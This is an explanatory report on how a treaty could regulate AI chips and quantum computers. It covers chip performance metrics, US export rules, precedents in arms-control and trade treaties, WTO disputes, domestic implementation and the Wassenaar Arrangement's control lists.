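# Regulating AI Chips and Quantum Computers by Treaty

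## What would a treaty on AI chips and quantum computers regulate?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for, or well suited to, the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Quantum computers, which are still at an early stage, process information by the rules of quantum physics. Both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. Several governments restrict their export through national law, and some of them coordinate these restrictions through voluntary arrangements. As of December 2026, no treaty obliges states to control either kind of hardware as such. Several authors have proposed binding rules, mostly for AI chips, that would require states to control who may buy, hold and use the hardware.

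### The machines

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer carries out varied instructions at high speed, a few at a time. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, requires multiplying and adding huge grids of numbers repeatedly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits that work because it has thousands of small arithmetic units running in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers adopted them for training around 2010 to 2012. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) only for the grid arithmetic.

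A CPU could in theory do the same calculations, but according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (2025), it is at such a disadvantage that cutting-edge training depends on specialised chips. These chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre GPU that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100's general-purpose circuits perform 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and its matrix units reach about 990 trillion on the shorter 16-bit numbers common in AI work. The chips also suit graphics and physical simulation, which use arithmetic similar to that of machine learning, so a rule on AI chips would also affect people who model the climate or design aircraft.

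A quantum computer works differently from an AI chip and has different uses. Its basic unit, the qubit, can hold a blend of 0 and 1, and a quantum program makes the paths to wrong answers cancel out and the paths to right answers reinforce each other. This speeds up only certain problems. The best known are simulating molecules and materials, and factoring very large numbers, which would break widely used forms of encryption. Nobody trains leading AI models on quantum computers. Physical qubits are also prone to error, so a useful machine needs many of them to produce one reliable qubit. Operations per second are a poor measure of such a machine, and export lists use the number and quality of its qubits instead. A treaty covering both kinds of hardware would therefore need a separate measure for each.

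### Measuring a chip

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of the arithmetic in a whole computation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second. The two are related like distance and speed, which is why a limit on hardware can work as a limit on training. One H100 at its full 16-bit speed would need about 32 years to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand of them would need under 12 days. Real systems run below their peak speed. At half speed, the thousand chips would take a little over three weeks.

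Speed alone is a poor basis for comparing chips, since most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. US export law corrects for this with total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule of the Commerce Department agency that licenses US exports:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

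A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The rule uses the manufacturer's peak figure, and if a chip handles several number lengths, it uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP16, the standard 16-bit format. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the US rule ignores the shortcut. Half of 1,979 is about 990 trillion operations, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so:

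TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

The result is almost the same for 8-bit operations. The chip performs about 1,979 trillion of these a second without the shortcut, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It rates one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824.

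TPP is a less reliable measure for newer chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists Nvidia's GB300 as performing 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 40,000 at 8 bits, equal to about 2.5 H100s, or 60,000 at 4 bits, equal to about 3.8. The formula uses the higher value. But the think tank found in December 2025 that AI companies had not worked out how to use the extra 4-bit speed for training, which suggests that TPP overstated the chip's value for training. The US rule also uses performance density, which divides TPP by chip area.

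### Licences, arrangements and treaties

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. The government publishes a control list with technical thresholds. An exporter whose product meets them must apply for a licence, describing the buyer and the intended use. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

How officials treat applications can matter as much as what is on the list. Until January 2026, applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused them by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept these chips on the control list but moved commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth under a set limit,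 to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they are exported.

The US government made that change under a 2018 statute that lets the agency skip prior notice and public comment, and the change took effect the day it was published. A single government writes a national rule and can loosen or tighten it when its policy shifts.

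A political arrangement lets states coordinate without legally binding them. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides which licences to grant, and a member that departs from the lists breaks no international law. Lawyers call such commitments soft law. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, found that most international initiatives on AI were soft law.

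A treaty binds the state under international law. A government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own statutes, although it can usually withdraw on the treaty's terms. The duty normally reaches companies through domestic law, which the state has to pass or maintain. Baker notes that a treaty could also place obligations directly on corporations, but that this is less common. A treaty might therefore look much like the existing licensing system to a chip exporter, but it would constrain the government more. If a treaty had fixed the terms for selling H200s, the United States could not have relaxed them alone in January 2026 without breaching it.

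### Transfer, possession, production and use

Transfer is the most familiar target because export licensing already regulates it. A binding version could be modeled on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. A chip treaty limited to transfer would require the least of governments, but it would not cover chips that a state makes for itself. It also might not cover remote access, in which a developer in one country rents chips in another over a network and no chip crosses a border. That would be a large omission, since most AI development runs on rented chips.

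Rules on possession would determine who may hold the hardware, how much they may hold, and whether they have to register it. The MIRI draft would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any such rule has to deal with chips that owners already have. The Institute for Progress estimated that by the end of 2025 the world would have installed about 5 million chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3.1 million from the newer Blackwell generation.

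Controls on production apply earlier, to the factories and the companies that equip them. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the production of certain chemicals, as well as their stockpiling and use. A production rule for AI chips could range from counting each chip as it leaves the factory to closing the factory. Counting would give inspectors a baseline for checking later declarations.

A treaty on use would govern what the chips compute. The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Limits on use come closest to the activity that worries the drafters, but they are also the hardest to check from outside, because the same chip in the same building can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. The European Union's AI Act restricts use in a different sense, prohibiting applications such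 as social scoring regardless of the hardware they run on.

The targets depend on one another. A limit on use is hard to enforce if inspectors do not know where the chips are, and a register of owners will be incomplete if nobody counts new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues therefore cover all the targets in one text, though they expect governments would split the provisions among several agreements. Quantum computers present the same choices and the same problem of remote access, since several makers already sell time on their machines over the internet.

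### Why regulate hardware?

A government worried about AI could regulate hardware, data, algorithms, finished models or the people who build them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for starting with hardware. It first argues that AI progress depends heavily on computing power, or compute. The amount used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and developers kept paying for more because larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. The paper also argues that compute is the easiest input to govern, for four reasons.

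Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its data centre needs permits, power lines and a building that can cover several football fields. The paper acknowledges that detection has limits, since an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. An inspector could also find the building without learning which models run inside it.

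Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy published algorithms and data at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Hardware can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips and compare their speed, memory and connections against published specifications. Talent is hard to measure this way, and governments that tried to control it would run into civil liberties problems. Finally, very few firms make the chips, so regulators have few places to look.

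These arguments support the view that control is feasible, but they don't show that any particular treaty is wise. Sastry and colleagues prescribe no specific policy and warn that careless controls could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing. The case for control also weakens if developers can get the same result with less hardware.

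### Who makes the chips

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to fabricate most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing processes of the time, and Samsung held the rest. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor in the same package and supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. An H100 has five of these stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

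Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPUs above 90% in early 2024, but that figure omits accelerators that are not GPUs. Google uses its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, so design is less concentrated than the 90% figure implies. This may matter little for a treaty, because the rival designers also rely on TSMC, and the factory is still the better place to count chips.

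Manufacturing had changed little by the end of 2025, when TSMC still made both Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. China is building a separate supply chain, in which the foundry SMIC makes processors for Huawei. The Institute for Progress expected China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as the US in 2026, because of shortages of both processors and high-bandwidth memory. Its estimate assumes that the United States and its allies keep restricting sales of chipmaking equipment, and it supports the think tank's case against selling Nvidia chips to China. The same analysis cites a forecast that SMIC's output for Huawei would grow about 2.75-fold during 2026, from a low base. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) concluded that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes control practical is getting shorter.

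Quantum computers have no equivalent of TSMC, since no single factory supplies all their makers. The makers are still trying out rival technologies, including superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms.

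## What does international law already require and permit?

International law already obliges states to control exports of nuclear material, toxic chemicals, ozone-depleting substances and conventional arms. A chip treaty could borrow from any of these rules. It would also have to fit with trade law, which generally forbids governments from restricting exports, and with each country's laws on property and searches.

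### How treaties make export control a duty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections in the buyer's country. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes its text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article III(2) forbids parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, which are declarations, accounting and inspections that show whether the state is keeping the agreement. The same condition applies to "equipment or material especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production" of plutonium and enriched uranium.

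The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections, which follow the material in the importing state and do not audit the exporter's licensing office. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish a breach. Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran after an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002.

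The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. A party may transfer these only to another party, according to a chapter on the convention in the World Trade Organization's *International export regulations and control*. Both governments must also notify the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 30 days before the transfer. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and since 2000 the convention has also barred parties from trading them with non-parties, with narrow exceptions. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. A party may sell these to a non-party whose government certifies the end use, names the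 end users and promises not to pass the chemicals on.

The OPCW inspects plants and can compare the declarations of exporting and importing states. Wasil and colleagues note that it can also make short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, to a site that another party suspects.

The Montreal Protocol uses trade limits to discourage states from staying outside the treaty. The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave parties one year to ban imports of the controlled substances from any state that had not joined. Later amendments extended the ban to each new group of chemicals, according to UNEP's current text. Parties must also license imports and exports. They report their trade and production to a secretariat every year, and a committee of parties handles non-compliance. The protocol has no inspectors. Baker suggests that members of a wider AI agreement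 could similarly deny chips to states that break the rules or refuse to join.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, lets the exporting state decide whether to approve a sale but sets the grounds for refusal. Before approving a sale, the state must assess whether the buyer might use the arms to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. If it finds an overriding risk, it "shall not authorize the export". Nobody inspects the assessment, and the main check is an annual report. China joined in 2020, but the United States signed without ratifying and Russia never signed.

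Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member without ratification because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" over items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A committee of the Council reviews national reports but has no inspectors. Related items include equipment on a national control list that someone could use to design such a weapon, so the resolution might cover a fast processor in some circumstances. It does not require states to control AI chips for their role in AI.

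### Keeping the list current

A chip treaty would need a quicker way to change its list than most of these instruments offer, because Nvidia now brings out a new generation of AI chips roughly every year. Sarin, by contrast, has not changed since states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids the problem by having no list of equipment. Since 1974 a group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, has published its own list of what it understands Article III(2) to cover, and it can revise that list without amending the treaty. The list is not binding, although the duty in Article III(2) is. Amending the treaty itself is close to impossible because Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. States have never amended it.

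The Arms Trade Treaty requires each party to keep a national control list covering broad categories such as battle tanks and combat aircraft. Amendments to the categories bind only the states that accept them. Resolution 1540 refers to lists kept elsewhere, so its scope changes when those lists change.

The chemical convention puts its lists in an annex. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the annexes bind parties just as the articles do. The annexes are easier to change than the articles, though. After a party proposes a technical change, the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it, and the executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval. The whole process takes about 14 months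 if everyone uses the full time. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties.

States first changed the schedules after the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the agents in October 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020. That twenty-month delay was acceptable for nerve agents that dated from the Cold War, but it would leave a new chip design outside the controls for a long time.

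The Montreal Protocol lets parties tighten the timetable for a listed chemical faster than they can add a new class of chemicals. A decision to tighten a timetable binds all parties, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice. If parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the decision by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Adding a new class of chemicals requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, but China did not accept it until 2021 and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

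This split would suit chips better than a list of products. The treaty could define AI chips by a formula, such as total processing performance, and let the parties vote each year to adjust the threshold. Extending the treaty to a different kind of machine would require ratification. The arrangement would be harder to apply to quantum computers, because the formula itself might need to change as rival technologies develop.

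Chips are also mass-market goods, which makes the chemical convention's tiers useful. A government could treat large shipments of data-centre accelerators like Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals and ask only for an end-use certificate for slower chips. The convention also requires companies to declare Schedule 3 plants only if they produce more than 30 tonnes a year. A chip treaty could set a similar threshold for a site's total capacity, which would exempt people who own a few gaming cards. The nuclear treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" would be less helpful, since the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

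Binding votes can change thresholds quickly, but a state that accepts them gives up some control over trade in a strategic good. The United States and China are each unlikely to do that in a body where other states could outvote them. Scher and colleagues deal with this by giving the decisions to an executive council that starts with only those two countries. Fewer governments would have to agree to each change, but all the others would be subject to thresholds they did not set.

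### The ban on export restrictions and the security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports by anything other than duties, taxes or charges, and it expressly mentions quotas and licences. China lost two major cases under this rule, on raw materials in 2012 and rare earths in 2014. Article I requires any advantage given to one member, including in export formalities, to be given to all. A licensing system that approves exports of AI chips or quantum computers to allies but refuses them to rivals would be hard to reconcile with either article.

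Governments defend such systems under Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns traffic in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly", or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole matter to the state invoking the exception.

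WTO panels have rejected that reading. In a 2019 ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that a state may judge for itself what is necessary, but that panels can decide whether one of the three situations exists. The state must also act in good faith, say what its security interest is, and show a plausible link between that interest and the measure. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly counted as an emergency.

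The United States did worse in December 2022, when panels found that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not respond to a war or a comparable emergency. Another panel reached the same conclusion that month about a US rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, noting that the United States and Hong Kong still cooperated in many areas.

Under these rulings, it is uncertain whether the chip controls are lawful. The United States could argue that advanced chips indirectly supply China's armed forces, a ground that panels have barely examined. It could also call its rivalry with China an emergency, although the two countries still trade on a huge scale. A panel might also ask why, if H200-class chips are too dangerous to export, the United States decided in January 2026 to consider licences for selling them in quantities up to half of US shipments. The United States might still win, because states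 have so much discretion to judge what is necessary.

### China's complaint at the WTO

China started a WTO case against the US chip controls (DS615) on 12 December 2022. This came days after the ruling on metal tariffs, according to *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* (2022), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page of the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists China's claims under GATT Articles I and XI and under Article X, which deals with publishing trade rules and applying them uniformly. China also invoked the WTO agreements on investment measures, intellectual property and services.

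The case has hardly moved. A complainant may ask for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations, and the other side can only briefly block it. Yet in January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel, and the latest documents it listed were two letters from February 2023. In one of them, USTR maintained that the WTO cannot review national security issues. Georgetown Law's *From Defense to Offense in WTO Disputes* describes a related argument the United States has since made in a clean-energy case, that the GATT's security exception also covers claims under the investment agreement. If panels accepted that argument, China would also lose one of its other legal routes in DS615.

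China has little to gain from pursuing the case, because the loser can prevent a final ruling. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which now has no members, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The European Union complained in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed access to a binding two-stage procedure since 11 December 2019. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the WTO, reported in February 2026 that the United States made such an appeal after a panel upheld Chinese claims about clean-energy tax credits. China may also prefer not to weaken Article XXI, which it would need to defend its own export licences for gallium, germanium and rare earths.

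Reform of the WTO's dispute system looks unlikely soon. Third World Network reported in April 2026 that the United States did not think a reformed system was viable. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) lists growing use of national-security exceptions among the strains the WTO identified.

Trade law does even less to limit restrictions on remote access to chips. A chip that crosses a border is a good, but renting out its computing power is a service, which a separate WTO agreement covers. That agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to sell in a member's market. It offers much less protection to a customer in China or Brazil when a government orders a foreign supplier to refuse them.

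### Goods made in other countries

A state may control what leaves its territory. The United States goes further with its foreign direct product rules, which claim authority over items made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended these rules again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A chip made in Taiwan with American design software can need a US licence before it goes to a third country, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

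International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and its nationals' conduct abroad. Many lawyers also accept jurisdiction over foreign acts that threaten the state's security or have substantial effects inside it. A chip sale between two foreign companies does not fit easily under territory or nationality, so the United States has to justify regulating it on the basis of security, effects, or the idea that US technology remains subject to US conditions wherever it goes.

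European governments rejected that idea in 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its equipment despite the US ban. The United States withdrew the measures that November. No international court has ruled on the current rules, and companies mostly obey them because a US blacklisting would cut them off from essential American goods and software.

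The rule that the United States put into effect on 19 November 2026 reaches further into other countries, covering foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new American permission if the operator changes how it uses them. That is closer to regulating a business on foreign soil than to controlling an export. China called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). This objection carries less weight because China announced a similar rule in October 2025 for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, though it suspended that rule a month later.

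### May one state rank all the others?

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argues more broadly in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that no international rule governs how one state ranks others for access to advanced chips. The US AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted every country into one of three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips without a licence, and states under arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most countries were in the middle tier, each with a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. These countries had no right to an explanation and no forum for appeal.

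The United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it, including its tiers, in November 2026. The legal point still applies because the new rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for extra licensing.

General international law supports much of the argument. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The principle of sovereign equality, on which the Völkerrechtsblog essay also relies, has never required a state to treat all its customers alike.

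Brazil and Malaysia belong to the WTO and could ask for a panel under Articles I and XI, so the essay's claim that affected states have no forum goes too far. The American security argument might even be weaker against these two countries than against China, because it depends on the risk that chips will end up with someone else. But the claim is close to right in practice, because they could not count on a final ruling and a small importer has little to retaliate with.

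It also concedes that any published criteria would divide states into groups too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not. The difference is that states consented to join the treaty and were promised peaceful nuclear technology in return.

### What a treaty would cure, and for whom

A chip treaty could remove most of these objections for states that join. Members would have agreed to the restrictions and would know the criteria. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control their own exports under their own laws, so the United States would have less reason to apply its export controls to their factories. Importers would get more stable rules, although treaties can allow members to withdraw. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary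 events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

A treaty cannot take away the existing rights of a state that has not accepted it. For example, in 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its companies from selling memory chips too cheaply, then monitored their export prices in other markets. The European Community, which had no part in the deal, complained under the GATT. In 1988 a panel found that the monitoring broke Article XI, even though Japan relied on informal pressure rather than legal orders. A treaty that barred chip sales to non-members would be open to the same complaint.

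WTO members can waive trade rules, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries trade rough diamonds only with one another. A waiver formally needs three-quarters of the membership, but members normally decide by consensus. The Kimberley Process had wide support, but a chip treaty that left out China or India would have trouble getting a waiver.

A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would settle the trade-law problem for every UN member, including those that did not want to join the scheme. Article XXI of the GATT allows action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, and Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. The resolution would need the support or abstention of all five permanent members, so the United States and China would have to agree first.

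Taiwan, the home of TSMC, does not fit any of these solutions well. In its request to join the DS615 consultations, it reported earning 26 percent of global semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to USTR. It belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory but has no seat at the UN, and China opposes its joining treaties meant for states. The chemical convention treats Taiwan as an outsider, and a chip treaty that did the same would cut its members off from their main supplier. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because the IAEA inspects Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A chip treaty would probably need a similar arrangement, which both Beijing and Taipei would have to tolerate.

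### From signature to domestic law

A state that signs a treaty is usually not bound by its terms until it ratifies the treaty. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. Congress can instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the WTO agreements in 1994. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, but its member states would probably also have to ratify a treaty that included rules on possession and inspections.

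Treaties also set conditions for taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by its three depositary governments and 40 other states. The IAEA's history suggests how long the whole process can take. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count seven years from the first American proposal for international control in 1946 to the speech that started serious talks. Negotiating the statute took another three years, and bringing it into force took one more. States can shorten the last step by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, if their constitutions allow this.

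Legislation can lag behind ratification. The US Senate approved the chemical convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing statute only in October 1998. Regulations under such a statute can be stricter than the treaty. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Part 710* (2006) requires American companies to notify their government at least 45 days before most Schedule 1 shipments, which leaves officials time to meet the treaty's 30-day deadline.

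Existing US export laws might not be broad enough to implement a chip treaty that covers remote access. The law firm WilmerHale doubts whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority for every part of its November 2026 rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which Congress did not pass. A treaty on renting chips would give Congress a reason to pass such a law, but ratification alone might not give the agency the authority it needs.

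Inspections also raise constitutional questions. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a search warrant if a site's owner refused entry, with a stricter kind of warrant for challenge inspections than for routine ones. Data centres hold customers' data and trade secrets, so their owners would probably resist inspections more than chemical plant owners did. Bernabei and colleagues note that Apple fought the FBI in 2016 over access to a suspect's iPhone, and that the dispute ended without a ruling. They recommend that any monitoring built into chips collect only what is needed to check a developer's stated purpose, and no training data.

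Governments would also have to decide who pays for chips that they seize, move or make less useful. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this to a programme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. Courts treat restrictions on use more leniently. In 1979 the Supreme Court found no taking when a law stopped dealers from selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, partly because the dealers could still keep them.

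A treaty that confiscated chips would resemble the raisin case, while one that only capped training runs would be closer to the feather case. The MIRI draft falls between them because it would gather chips into monitored facilities but let owners keep running existing models. Owners forced to move their machines would have a reasonable claim for the cost of the move, and perhaps for lost business.

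Compensating chip owners could be expensive. The roughly 5 million Hopper chips installed by the end of 2025 would have cost about $155 billion at that year's H100 price of about $31,000. Compensation at market value would be lower, because resale value falls as newer chips appear, and it would be divided among several governments. Some owners would be foreign companies, many of which could claim under investment treaties. These treaties commonly require compensation for expropriation, although the United States and China have no such treaty with each other.

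The US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets owners sue the government for property taken through the acts of international inspectors. A chip statute could copy that clause. It could also set a price schedule in advance, as Australia did when it bought back about 650,000 firearms after banning them in 1996. Owners would then know how much they would be paid, and fewer would have a reason to hide their chips.

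## What does the Wassenaar Arrangement control, and why has it stalled?

The drafters of a chip treaty could start its control list from the common lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already include some computers and chipmaking machines. All 42 members must agree before those lists change. Russia is a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it has blocked new entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and AI chips. Other members have responded by adopting matching controls of their own.

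### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist states through the 17-member Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom had no treaty or charter and ran on a staff of about 30 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. It was still stricter than its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because any member could generally block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

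Even under CoCom, enforcement was left to national governments. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the controllers. When the sale became public in 1987, CoCom could not impose a penalty. Japan prosecuted two Toshiba Machine executives, and the US Congress banned imports of the company's products for three years.

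CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. The American and Russian presidents agreed in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and CoCom's members began negotiating a successor that November. CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 founding states (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). Russia was among them. The Arrangement names no target country, and no member can veto another's sale, but its founders kept CoCom's rule that all members must agree to any change in the control list.

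### How an item gets onto the list

A member government starts the process by proposing an entry. Technical specialists from the member states then meet in the Experts Group in Vienna to negotiate thresholds low enough to cover goods with military value but high enough to exclude ordinary commercial ones. The plenary, which normally meets each December, can adopt the entry only by consensus. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a November 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

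The entry has no legal force until each state writes it into its own law, which takes more time. The plenary agreed to its 2025 changes on 3 and 4 December 2025, and the EU's version took effect on 20 November 2026.

Each government still decides which exports to license, but members tell one another about certain refusals. If a member approves a sale of a sensitive dual-use item that another member refused in the previous three years, it should notify the rest, but the sale can go ahead. Two members can therefore apply the same list to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions.

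NTI notes that the Arrangement has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, and nobody inspects members' licensing offices or the goods after delivery. China is not a member. According to a 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members had doubts about its record on proliferation, and China then lost interest. Taiwan is not a member either, but CSIS counts it with Singapore and Israel among the non-members that have adopted similar controls.

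### Computers and chips on the list

The list measures computers by adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a design associated with older supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The list covers computers with an APP above 70. The threshold was 0.75 when governments adopted the measure in 2006, and they have raised it repeatedly to keep ordinary commercial machines off the list.

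Long numbers suit the simulations used to design weapons and aircraft, but AI work mostly uses shorter ones, so APP is a poor guide to a machine's value for AI. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight H100s can perform about 536 trillion 64-bit operations a second with its matrix units. Its APP is about 161 (0.3 × 536), well above the threshold. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit capacity from its later B300 chip, and a server with eight of those performs about 10 trillion such operations a second. The B300 server is better for AI, because each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, but its APP is only about 3, or 9 with the higher weight, which is below the threshold.

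The entries for individual chips mostly concern special features, such as resistance to radiation or very fast conversion of analogue signals. One old entry covers "neural network integrated circuits" and sets no threshold. Governments have not applied it to ordinary GPUs, and both the United States and the EU later wrote separate entries for AI chips.

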